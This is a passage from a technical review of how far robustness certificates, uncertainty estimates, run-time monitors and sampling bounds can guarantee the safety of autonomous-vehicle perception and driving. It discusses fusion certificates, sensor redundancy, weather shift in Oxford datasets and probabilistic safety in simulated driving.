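If two changes are each 70% of their own radius, the squares of those fractions add up to 0.98, just under the limit of 1. At 80% they add up to 1.28, so the joint certificate fails even though each change is well within its own radius.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that when inputs mix discrete data, such as words, with continuous data, such as pixel values, separate thresholds for the two kinds of data cannot in general describe the joint worst case. Separate certificates therefore do not combine into a joint one.

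Late fusion can strengthen the guarantee if the merging rule uses only each detector's yes-or-no answer. Suppose the camera detector is certified to report a pedestrian for every image in a set A, and the lidar detector for every point cloud in a set B. If the car reacts when either detector reports a pedestrian, it cannot miss her as long as at least one sensor's input is in its certified set, however badly the other sensor fails. A rule that requires both detectors to agree needs both inputs to be in their sets, and a majority vote among three certified detectors needs two. The "either" rule also passes on every false alarm, so proving that the car will not react to a pedestrian who isn't there requires certifying both detectors against false alarms.

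If a system averages its detectors' confidence scores, proving that each detector's answer stays the same does not prove that the combined answer will. Suppose the camera detector gives a score of 0.9, the lidar detector gives 0.2, and anything above 0.5 counts as a pedestrian. The average is 0.55, so the car reports a pedestrian. Perturbations then lower the scores to 0.6 and 0.1. Neither detector has changed its answer, but the average is now 0.35 and the car no longer reports the pedestrian. A useful certificate for such a system has to bound the scores. If the program also matches boxes by position, the proof must show that the boxes still match.

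### The redundancy calculation

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss an object once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million cases. But suppose 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. That shared cause produces 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 joint failures in 100,000 cases. The other 95% add 0.00095², just under one in a million. The total is about 5.1 in 100,000, roughly 51 times the independent figure. Adding a third channel that the same cause also disables would still leave the rate at 5 in 100,000, whereas three independent channels would fail together once in a billion cases.

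To keep the joint rate below two in a million, common causes can account for no more than about one failure in 1,000. Showing this at 95% confidence requires about 3,000 failures of one channel, none shared, which would take about 3 million cases to collect. But 3 million cases without a joint failure would already show that the joint rate is below one in a million. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers have another reason to believe the failures are independent.

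*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines whether redundant networks make errors independently, using networks that recognise three-dimensional digits from different viewing directions. It concludes that this independence cannot be assumed, even when the networks use different sources of data. The result is preliminary, and two views of a digit differ much less than a camera image and a lidar scan do.

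Still, common causes are easy to find for real sensors. Heavy rain blurs the camera's view and scatters laser pulses. Training labels can be another common cause. If annotators find cyclists in the camera images and copy their boxes into the point clouds, a cyclist they overlook is unlabeled in the training data of both networks. Both may then learn to ignore similar cyclists.

A calibration fault is a shared source of error that health checks on individual sensors can miss. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the fault shifts measurements while each sensor still appears healthy, and a fusion network cannot correct the shift by weighting one sensor more heavily than another. The paper also lists frozen frames and delays among the software faults that corrupt data before fusion.

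### Certificates for fused models

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a network that labels each pixel of a road scene as free road or not. The network takes a colour photograph and a depth image from the KITTI Road collection, each 375 by 1,242 pixels. The perturbation set lets an attacker change up to r1 pixels in the photograph and r2 in the depth image, anywhere and by any amount. Like the point-cloud method *PointGuard*, MMCert classifies random samples of the input and takes a vote. Each sample contains 9,000 pixels from the photograph and 1,000 from the depth image.

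A label is safe when its share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − s), apart from small rounding terms, where s is the probability that a sample avoids every altered pixel in both images. This probability is the product of the probabilities for the two images, so changes to one image reduce the number that can be tolerated in the other. Wang and colleagues take 100 samples per scene. Even if all 100 agree, their formula can certify changes to only about 19 pixels of the photograph alone, or about 170 of the depth image alone. If the attacker changes equal numbers in both, the limit is about 17 in each, out of 465,750. Unlimited sampling would raise the limit in each image to about 32. MMCert gave better guarantees than a method adapted from single images in every combination Wang and colleagues tested, but a small sticker on a nearby car would cover more pixels than MMCert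 can certify.

The turns and distances in COMMIT are closer to what happens in traffic, and they change both the image and the point cloud when a model fuses the two. Huang, Li and colleagues tested two fused models. CLOCs combines candidate boxes from separate camera and lidar detectors, while FocalsConv uses image features inside a lidar-based network. The table compares them with MonoCon, which uses only a camera, and SECOND, which uses only lidar. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of 62 scenes with a certificate that the detector's confidence stays above 0.8. The second is the percentage with a certificate that the box meets the same overlap criterion as before.

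| Detector | Turn up to 10° | Turn up to 20° | Turn up to 30° | Distance 10–11 m | Distance 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 64.5 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs (both) | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 69.4 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 67.7 / 79.0 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 54.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

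CLOCs has the best overall record and is the only model with certificates of both kinds over the full range of distances. But fusion does not help everywhere. For turns of up to 20°, SECOND has certified boxes in every scene, while CLOCs, which contains SECOND, has them in only 69.4%. Much of that gap probably comes from a loose bound, since a direct search found a bad box from CLOCs in just one of the 62 scenes. FocalsConv has a more serious weakness, because for turns of up to 15° or more, the search found an angle in every scene at which its box overlapped too little with the true one.

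Huang and colleagues' 2025 conference version of the work highlights confident detection in all scenes and good boxes in 53.23% of them for turns of up to 30°. In the 2024 results, the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs. For CLOCs alone, the share of scenes certified for both confident detection and good boxes could be anywhere from 3.2% to 50%. The experiments used images of only 64 by 87 pixels, and the perturbations did not include calibration errors, delays or rain.

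Delattre and colleagues (2026) tested their method on tabular data and on a filter for harmful combinations of text and images, though it could in principle apply to a mixture of deleted lidar points and altered pixels. They also tried MMCert-style sampling on examples where the text and image were harmful only in combination. It certified none of them, because the smoothed filter no longer classified the combination as harmful. A detector that can identify an object only by using two sensors together might have the same problem.

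### When one sensor cannot cover for another

Tests of fused models show that they can depend heavily on one sensor. Zhou and colleagues altered either the camera images or the radar data of five models, without access to the models' internals. The camera changes reduced performance far more. Under strong vertical motion blur, the average precision of the detector CRN fell from 0.473 to 0.354. In a separate set of tests, deleting 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's average precision only from 0.575 to 0.559. The strong blur also raised the average error of Cam&mmWave, a model that estimates distances, to about five times its normal level, though its radar data were intact.

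The fall in CRN's score may understate the effect of blur. Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera of the six on each car in the nuScenes dataset. CRN and the other detector, RADIANT, each lost about a quarter of its average precision, and stronger blur made little further difference. The remaining score may therefore have come mostly from the other five cameras, in which case radar compensated for very little of the loss in the front view.

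Zhou and colleagues describe the detectors as comparatively robust to radar attacks, but this robustness partly reflects how little the detectors use radar. The detectors typically propose objects from the image and then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. If a detector misses an object in the image, the radar data has little chance of adding it.

Middle-fusion detectors that combine camera and lidar have similar problems. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) report that these detectors can degrade significantly when a sensor fails. They add a small network after the fusion step to repair the merged features, but the gain was only 1.2% when a camera dropped out.

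An attacker can also alter the scene that all the sensors observe. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a single object that misled camera and lidar together, so that the driving system failed to detect it. The researchers 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors. Designers of fused systems had assumed that an attacker would not or could not affect all the sensors at once. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar perception, describes a later object that misled lidar, camera and radar.

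An attacker does not always need to affect every sensor. The survey includes an attack that deceived a fusion model through its lidar data alone, and Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked fusion models through the camera in *Fusion Is Not Enough*. In such models, corrupted data from one sensor can outweigh sound data from another. The redundancy calculation, however, assumes that the system fails only if both channels fail.

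### Radar and fusion at Oxford

The Oxford Robotics Institute has worked extensively on radar, mostly to improve performance rather than to prove robustness. *The Oxford Radar RobotCar Dataset* (2019) adds radar recordings to the institute's earlier collection of drives around Oxford. Newman and colleagues also developed several methods that estimate a vehicle's motion from radar alone, including in difficult conditions. These methods give a vehicle a second way to track its movement when camera images are poor, but they do not help it recognise pedestrians.

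*Distant Vehicle Detection Using Radar and Vision* (Chadwick, Maddern and Newman, 2019) uses radar to improve the recognition of distant vehicles in camera images. A distant car may be only a few pixels high, too small for a neural network to identify reliably from the image alone. Radar measures speed through the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when its source or reflector moves. A moving radar return can therefore indicate that a small group of pixels is a vehicle rather than background. Chadwick and colleagues found that radar and camera together detected vehicles better than the camera alone.

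Each sensor thus supplies information that the other lacks, but this does not mean that either could do the whole job alone. If the detector needs both the pixels and the radar return to recognise a distant car, losing either one may make it miss the car. Training labels can also link the sensors. Chadwick and colleagues used a camera with a longer focal length to label distant vehicles automatically, then transferred the labels to the ordinary camera's images. A vehicle that the labelling camera missed would be absent from the combined detector's training labels, even if the radar had registered it.

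Oxford appears to have published no certificate for a fused perception system. Its verification papers cover networks with one kind of input, and the institute's fusion research relies on measured performance.

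## Do the guarantees hold in new weather, light and places?

Every certificate described so far covers a region around a recorded or simulated input. Suppose a verifier has certified 10,000 photographs of Oxford streets on dry afternoons, each within an L∞ radius of 2/255. A photograph of one of those streets in snow lies outside all 10,000 regions, so the certificates don't constrain the network's answer and are no evidence that the answer is correct.

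A much milder change has the same effect. When a cloud covers the sun, a camera might record the grey of the road as 0.4 instead of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A driver sees the same road, but each road pixel has changed by about 25 colour steps, more than twelve times the certified distance. If all 150,528 numbers in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels fall by 0.1, the L2 distance is about 38.8. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on ImageNet was down to 12% at a radius of 3.

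A larger ball would not solve this, for the same reason as with turned cars in point clouds. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains the darker photograph, but also every picture in which the pixels change independently by up to 25 steps, and some of those will probably cause errors even in a network that handles cloudy weather well.

The share of images that a verifier can certify does not carry over to new conditions either. If the verifier certifies 66% of a random sample of test photographs, it should certify about 66% of further photographs from the same source. In another city or season, the share could be much higher or lower.

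### One route over nineteen months

Oxford has unusually good recordings of naturally occurring changes in driving conditions. Between May 2014 and December 2015, Newman's group drove a Nissan Leaf with six cameras and several lidars through central Oxford, about twice a week on average. *1 Year, 1000km*, by Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues, describes more than 100 traversals of a route of roughly 10 km, with almost 20 million images. The drives include heavy rain, snow, low sun and night, and researchers can use labels to select drives by condition. During the recording period, builders also converted a junction with traffic lights into a roundabout.

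Some of the variation came from the main camera, whose exposure software reacted slowly and occasionally produced overexposed frames. But the team wiped the lenses and lidar windows before each drive, so the recordings understate the dirt that a car in daily use would collect. A person drove throughout. The dataset was meant for research on mapping and localisation (working out where a vehicle is), and *Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset* (Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues, 2020) later added centimetre-accurate positions for 72 traversals for that purpose.

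The institute's next project on changing conditions, Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX), took a Jaguar Land Rover to the countryside and off-road. *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)* (Gadd, De Martini and colleagues, 2020) proposes a vehicle that measures how well its own perception is working and adapts its behaviour to the result. In the paper's example, heavy rain lowers the performance of camera-based localisation by 5%, and the vehicle switches to radar, slows down and explains why. The paper is a research agenda and reports no test of this behaviour. It lists probabilistic guarantees and safety arguments for machine learning among the open issues.

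### Segmentation in London, the New Forest and Scotland

Williams, De Martini and colleagues used SAX to measure how far a perception network deteriorates. For *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024), they labelled every pixel in more than 700 SAX images from three places. They used these images to test a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. The network classified 57.1% of pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest and 39.4% in the Scottish Highlands. Part of the drop occurs because Cityscapes has no class for some things, such as horses and lochs, so any answer there counts as wrong.

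Williams and colleagues wanted the network to flag its own errors. Their method, γ-SSL, converts each pixel into a list of 256 numbers and compares it with the average list for each known class. If the similarity to the closest class is above a threshold γ, the network assigns the pixel to that class. Otherwise it marks the pixel as uncertain. With γ at 0.7, for instance, the network labels a pixel "road" if its similarity to that class is 0.9, but marks a pixel on a horse as uncertain if its highest similarity is 0.5.

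The network learns this from unlabelled images of the new place. It is given two versions of each image, with different crops and colours. If a pixel gets the same class in both, training treats that class as probably right and reinforces it. The network also learns to place inconsistent pixels outside the threshold. This method assumes that consistency indicates accuracy, so a network that labels a horse "vegetation" in both versions would learn to do so confidently.

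The rival methods mostly estimate epistemic uncertainty, which *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* defines as uncertainty about the model that more training data can reduce. An ensemble trains several networks and measures how much their predictions differ, while dropout runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pixel receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. BDD is a larger and more varied collection of American driving images.

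| Method | Labelled training data | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, better of two scores | Cityscapes | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| Ensemble of ten, by entropy | Cityscapes | 0.603 | 0.629 | 0.608 |
| γ-SSL | Cityscapes | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| γ-SSL, trained on London first | Cityscapes | – | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble of ten, by entropy | BDD | 0.785 | 0.854 | 0.866 |
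| γ-SSL, trained on London first | BDD | – | 0.882 | 0.855 |

The abstract's 10.7% gain in AUROC for Scotland is relative, and it compares γ-SSL trained first on London with the simpler version of γ-SSL. The gain over the best outside method is about 17%. But this advantage depends on the labelled data, and when that data is BDD, an ordinary ensemble does slightly better in Scotland than γ-SSL. The ensemble is much slower, processing about 17 images a second on a graphics processor, compared with 183 for γ-SSL.

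The paper's other figures allow an estimate of how many errors get through at a given threshold, which an AUROC does not show. At the threshold that scores best when wrong certainty counts more than needless doubt, about 7% of the pixels that γ-SSL marks as certain in London are wrong, compared with about 28% in Scotland without the London stage.

Developers also have to visit the new place before the vehicle drives there. When Williams and colleagues trained the method on Cityscapes images only, its AUROC in Scotland fell to 0.669. The network trained with Scottish images did transfer to WildDash, a worldwide collection with weather and places absent from its training data, and scored 0.852 against the best rival's 0.803. In a follow-up, *Masked Gamma-SSL* (2024), Williams, Gadd and colleagues simplified the training and started from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained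 on broad data. They report that the new version consistently outperforms other methods of estimating uncertainty on tests that include the SAX images.

### Driving policies on unfamiliar roads

Michelmore and colleagues found that rain alone made their simulated controller less safe. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas, Gal and colleagues at Oxford and Berkeley changed the shape of the road instead. They trained a driving policy in one simulated town and used their benchmark, CARNOVEL, to test it on features that town lacked, including hills, roundabouts and turns that are not right angles.

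Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains several networks to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. Disagreement between the networks signals an unfamiliar scene. RIP can choose the path with the highest average score or the path whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three networks give a path through a roundabout scores of 9, 8 and 1, and give a slower path 6, 6 and 5. The first path has the higher average, but the worst-case rule chooses the slower one because its lowest score is 5 rather than 1. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

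| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Learning by cheating | 0 | 50.0 | 8.0 |
| Deep imitative model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| RIP, average | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| RIP, worst case | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Learning by cheating and the deep imitative model had both scored almost 100% on an established benchmark in the same simulator, where the test town resembled the training town. RIP improved on them everywhere but still failed most of its roundabout runs. A policy trained on Oxford's junction before it was rebuilt could face the same problem afterwards.

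Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. They found that RIP's disagreement score helped predict crashes, but the deep imitative model's likelihood score did not. In a variant called AdaRIP, high disagreement triggers a request for an expert to take over, and the networks learn from the expert's driving. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations. In the experiments, the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which is always available and alert. The networks can also lose earlier skills as they learn new ones.

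### Certifying haze instead of pixels

A certificate can cover a large change if the pixels have to change together. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, a project of York, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, describe haze by the formula

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where x is a pixel's original colour, C the colour of the haze and ε its density, from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). With white haze at a density of 0.3, a black pixel moves from 0 to 0.3, or about 77 colour steps, and a grey one from 0.5 to 0.65. The perturbation set contains the image at every density from 0 up to a chosen limit. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, but here a single unknown, ε, determines all of them.

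Paterson and colleagues gave this formula, along with the network, to the complete verifier Marabou, which covers every density up to the limit.

The proofs covered 30 photographs of one German speed limit sign and two small networks. Ordinary testing had found the same limits in all 30 cases. The proofs also show that pixel distances predict tolerance of haze poorly. For one photograph, a pixel change of 0.002 was enough to fool either network, but one network withstood haze up to a density of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another photograph, the network fooled by the smaller pixel change (0.002 against 0.006) tolerated more haze (0.623 against 0.525). An engineer who chose between the networks by their tolerance of pixel changes could therefore pick the worse one for fog.

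A haze certificate can also be valid but worthless. In tests on six networks, haze barely affected the two most accurate ones on signs for one speed limit, even at full density, because both output that limit for a blank image. A certificate for these signs would therefore not show that the network can recognise the signs through haze.

Paterson and colleagues tested contrast, blur and haze but proved results only for haze. Haze is easier because it changes each pixel in proportion to ε, whereas their contrast formula divides by 1 − ε and the weights in their blur formula follow a bell curve. Rotating a photograph adds sines and cosines, and the rotated pixels fall between the original pixel positions. A verifier can enclose such curves between straight lines over short intervals, as 3DCertify does for rotated point clouds, but here too the number of intervals multiplies when several changes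 occur together.

The guarantee applies to real weather only if the formula models that weather accurately. DeepCert assumes uniform haze, which is reasonable for a cropped sign whose parts are all equally far away. Across a whole road scene, haze obscures distant objects more than near ones. Haze that blocks 10% of the light from an object 10 metres away blocks about 65% from one 100 metres away. The formula also leaves out reflections on wet tarmac, drops on the lens and the glare of headlights in fog. Each proof starts from a clear photograph of the object, so it cannot cover a kind of sign that nobody has photographed.

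### Letting a generative model define the images

A generative model could supply the perturbation set for changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as a street turning from dry to wet. This model, G, is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image. If changing z makes the street gradually wetter, the set can be all images G(z) for z in some box. A verifier can then treat G and the perception network as one network with input z, and try to prove that the answer is the same for every z in the box. The combined network has more undecided units than the perception network alone, so the proof takes more computation.

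The guarantees depend on the assumption that G can produce every image the camera might record, which no proof about the networks can establish. Engineers can test it by taking photographs that were not used to train G, finding the z that reproduces each one most closely, and measuring the largest remaining pixel difference. They can then add a norm ball of that radius around every generated image. If the difference is 0.1, the enlarged set includes the same independent pixel changes that made the cloud example impossible to certify. If the difference is tiny and 3,000 random photographs all fall inside the set, no more than about 0.1% of photographs from that source fall outside it, with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to that source, so a test on photographs from a dry summer doesn't show whether the set covers images of snow.

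Realistic weather generators exist, but people have mostly used them for purposes other than verification. *Welcome to Oxford Brookes & Our Related Research* (Bradley, 2023) describes work at Oxford Brookes, a separate university, that Newman co-authored. The work enlarged a training set by adding bad weather to street scenes with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. More varied training data can make a network more accurate in rain, but it doesn't prove anything about how the network behaves in rain. The RobotCar drives would be a useful test of a generator's coverage, because they show the same streets in real rain and snow.

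### Stopping when the input looks unfamiliar

A run-time monitor checks whether the current input resembles the data used to train and test the network. If it does not, the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand over control. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built such monitors that need no access to the perception network. A foundation model converts each training image into a list of numbers, or vector, and a statistical model learns which vectors are common. The simplest version averages the training vectors and measures how closely a new image's vector points in the same direction as the average. More elaborate versions estimate how densely the training vectors fill each region of the vector space.

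Keser and colleagues compared four foundation models and five statistical models on street scenes with fog, changed lighting and unexpected objects. A foundation model combined with density estimation detected unfamiliar images better than established methods did. Discarding the flagged images also improved the results of a separate segmentation network, so the flagged images included ones that cause errors.

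False alarms limit how a vehicle can use such a monitor. A standard measure in this field sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. At ten frames a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images means a false alarm every two seconds on average, even on familiar roads. Engineers could require several alarms in a row before the car responds, but neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms also come in runs. At 54 km/h, the car also travels 15 metres during each second of waiting.

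A monitor can deteriorate along with the network it checks. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested a segmentation network on images with added noise and blur. When both were strong, the network's overlap score fell from 0.764 to 0.186, and the AUROC of its error detection fell from 0.765 to 0.655. The paper describes the AUROC's decline as slower, at 14% against 75% for the overlap score. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so error detection lost over 40% of its advantage over chance. Mild noise and blur caused all of that loss, lowering the AUROC to 0.648 and the overlap score to 0.517.

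More recent work uses foundation models to find individual unknown objects on the road. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) combines a depth estimate from a single camera with the confidence of SAM 2, a general segmentation model, in recognising the road surface. The method can then rule out smooth, flat patches, such as road markings, as obstacles. It needs no training on examples of unknown objects, but it makes safety depend on how SAM 2 behaves in unfamiliar conditions. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) notes that the reliability of such models has not been studied enough on images that differ substantially from their training data.

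A monitor can detect dangerous inputs only if they differ from the training data in the features it measures. A monitor that scores the whole scene may raise no alarm when the detector misses a child in a familiar street. Formal verification does not remove this limitation, because a proof such as PREMAP2's establishes only which inputs will trigger the alarm. The vehicle also needs a safe response to an alarm, and stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than driving on slowly.

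### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A robustness certificate gives no guarantee that the answer is correct. Conformal prediction works with any network, but an inaccurate one produces large, unhelpful sets.

The usual version needs labelled images that were not used in training. Engineers compute an error score for each image, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave the true class. With 999 images and a target of 90%, they sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold q. For a new image, the method returns every class whose score would be at most q.

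If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The score therefore falls among the lowest 900 with a probability of at least 90%, and when it does, the returned set contains the true class. The proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the images carries no information.

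The 90% is an average over all conditions. Suppose 90% of the calibration images show daylight and 10% show night. The method's prediction sets could contain the true class for 92% of daylight images and only 72% of night images, and still reach 90% overall. Coverage would then be 72% on a drive made entirely at night. It could be zero in snow, which the calibration images don't include. A snowy image is not exchangeable with the calibration images, so its score no longer has an equal chance of taking each rank among theirs.

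Several repairs are possible, each with its own condition:

- Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, if they have enough labelled images of each and the car knows which applies.
- They can give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. This works if they know how much more common each kind of image has become, and if the relation between images and labels has stayed the same. No weighting helps with snow if no calibration image contains any.
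- The car can raise or lower q as errors come to light, which keeps the long-run error rate near its target. But someone has to tell the car the right answer soon after each prediction, and the guarantee allows a run of errors just after the weather changes.

Even in constant weather, frames from one drive resemble each other far more than they resemble frames from other drives. If the 999 images come from only ten drives, they are not exchangeable with frames from an eleventh, and they provide much less evidence than 999 independent images would.

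Developers can use the same ranking argument to set a monitor's threshold so that the monitor raises a false alarm on at most 5% of familiar inputs. But the argument gives no bound on how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will miss, because that depends on images nobody has collected.

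## Can a guarantee be carried from the network to the vehicle's motion?

A moving vehicle forms a closed loop with its surroundings because its actions change what its sensors detect next. A certificate for one frame covers only the network's output for that frame. That output affects how the car moves, so the next frame may be one that no certificate covers.

### Errors that add up and errors that do no harm

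Suppose a camera-based controller steers a car at 15 metres per second with a heading 1° off the direction of the road. The car drifts sideways by about 26 centimetres a second and can leave its lane within a few seconds, although no single steering command looks badly wrong. The drift also changes the camera's images. Careful driving produces few images from the edge of a lane, so a controller trained on it may make larger errors as the car gets closer to the edge.

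Many single-frame errors do no harm. Suppose two detectors each run at ten frames a second and miss a pedestrian in 10 out of 100 frames. One misses scattered frames, which a tracker can bridge. The other misses ten frames in a row, while the car travels 15 metres. Their per-frame accuracy is the same, so only the whole sequence shows the difference.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, an early Oxford study, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) investigated whether a simulated driving network was less certain when it was about to make a mistake. To decide which steering angles were mistakes, they drew a straight line from the car at the predicted angle for each of 200 images, covering roughly three seconds of travel, and labelled the image "unsafe" if the line left the road. But their simulator supplied about six images a second, so the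 network would issue about 18 more commands in those three seconds, and the next one might correct the error. An "unsafe" label on one image is therefore weak evidence that the car would crash.

### Probabilistic safety

In the study of end-to-end controllers introduced earlier, Michelmore and colleagues judged whole drives. They describe the scene at time step k by a state x_k, which includes the position and speed of the car and of everyone else on the road. An engineer chooses a set X of safe states, such as those in which the car is inside its lane and has hit nothing. Probabilistic safety is then

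η1 = P(x_k is in X for every k from 0 to T),

the probability that the car stays safe from the start of a scenario until step T. An odd steering command that causes no trouble does not lower η1, but small errors that together take the car off the road do.

Nobody can calculate η1 directly for a car that steers by camera. Michelmore and colleagues therefore run a simulator n times and use the share of safe runs as an estimate. If

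n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²),

the estimate lies within θ of the true η1 with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, both θ and γ are 0.05, so n must exceed 3.69/0.005, which means 738 runs. An error of 0.001 at the same confidence takes about 1.8 million, because the error enters the formula squared.

The bound applies to any controller, however complicated, because it uses only whether the car stayed safe in each run. It also fixes the number of runs in advance, so many computers can share the work. But when failures are rare, it requires more runs than necessary. If all 738 runs are safe, the formula shows only that η1 is at least 0.95. A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. A controller that fails in 0.41% of runs would complete 738 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, so η1 is at least 0.9959 with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning,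 showing that the failure probability is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does. Michelmore and colleagues note that methods which decide when to stop as results come in may need fewer runs.

### Decision confidence

A second measure, real-time decision confidence (η2), applies to a single moment of a drive. Each random draw of a Bayesian neural network's weights gives a complete network with its own steering angle, and η2 is the probability that this angle is within a chosen tolerance ε of the one the car uses.

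This measurement helps detect when averaging the draws produces a dangerous steering angle. Suppose half of the draws steer left around an obstacle in the middle of the road and half steer right. The average angle points straight at the obstacle. No draw is close to that average, so η2 is 0 for a small ε. If the controller instead uses the most common angle, as it did in the experiments, η2 is about 0.5, which still clearly indicates uncertainty.

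The sampling bound also applies to η2, using draws of the network's weights instead of simulated drives. In the 2018 study, a desktop computer processed six images a second, running the network 128 times on each. At 95% confidence, 128 draws estimate η2 to within 0.12, and estimating it to within 0.05 again takes 738 draws. The later study reduced the computation needed for each repeated draw by keeping most of the network fixed and treating only its last few layers as random.

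A high η2 means that the draws agree, and they can agree on a wrong angle. The value also depends on how engineers approximate the distribution over weights, since they cannot compute it exactly. Michelmore and colleagues compared three approximations on the same basic network:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo collects many sets of weights through a random search that visits likely weights more often.
- Mean-field variational inference fits a separate bell curve to each weight.
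- Monte Carlo dropout is the dropout method described earlier.

### Stopping for an obstacle

The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller received a 64-by-48-pixel greyscale image from one forward-facing camera and chose only the steering angle, in steps of a tenth of the full range to either side. All the training images showed clear weather at noon.

For the first test, Michelmore and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car and let η2 trigger warnings. If η2 fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted its operator. If it fell below 0.6, the car braked to a stop and prompted the operator to take over. The car also slowed down if η2 was high but mutual information exceeded 0.45. Mutual information is high when individual draws are confident but disagree. The 2018 study had reported, as a preliminary result, that it changed significantly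 up to five seconds before a crash.

In unfamiliar conditions, the controller with variational inference had a safety probability of 0.00 without warnings and 0.90 with them, each with an error margin of 0.05. In the conditions it was trained for, its safety probability was 1.00 and the warnings never made it stop.

This is a large improvement, but the researchers chose the thresholds after watching how the controller's uncertainty rose on runs towards the obstacle, so the 0.90 applies to situations where uncertainty rises in a similar way. An obstacle that the network confidently treats as open road would produce no warning. The gap of 0.1 between the two thresholds is also small compared with the sampling error. With 128 draws, a true η2 of 0.65 could be estimated at anything from 0.53 to 0.77, so the car might stop, slow down or carry on. The car became safer by stopping and asking for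 help, which requires an operator ready to take over and no one driving close behind.

### The roundabout

In a second test, the car started about 10 metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing boundaries drawn along the road. CARLA's built-in autopilot supplied the training drives. Michelmore and colleagues then varied the weather.

Averaged over all the weather conditions, the safety probability was 0.766 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.91 for variational inference. The draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo varied widely, which can help with warnings but also took the car outside the boundaries more often. Variational inference failed mainly by veering into the centre lane. Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but including rain lowered its average from 0.87 to 0.58.

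The figures for dropout depend on how much rain the test contains. If 0.58 is a simple average over runs, at least a third of the runs must have been in rain, because with less rain even a controller that failed every wet run would have scored higher. On a road where it rains a tenth of the time, such a controller would average about 0.78, though it would still fail every time in the rain. As with the day-and-night average in conformal prediction, the separate scores for wet and dry runs are more informative.

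Michelmore and colleagues propose using low scores to decide where to collect more training data. They think retraining the dropout network in all weathers would probably give a perfect score, but they did not test this.

### What more runs cannot fix

The sampling bound limits only the error from running the simulator a finite number of times. Suppose the simulator overstates the probability of a safe drive by 0.02 because its rain is too light or its tyres grip too well. After 1.8 million runs, the estimate will be within 0.001 of the simulator's probability but still about 0.02 above the real one.

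Engineers could look for this discrepancy by comparing simulated drives with real ones, but by the same formula they would need about 18,000 real drives through the same scenario to know the real safety probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. They would have to repeat the comparison for other scenarios, since a simulator that is accurate on a dry straight road may be poor on a wet roundabout. They could also compare smaller things, such as braking distances or the network's output on matching real and simulated images. This would take less driving, but it wouldn't show how those differences affect a whole journey.

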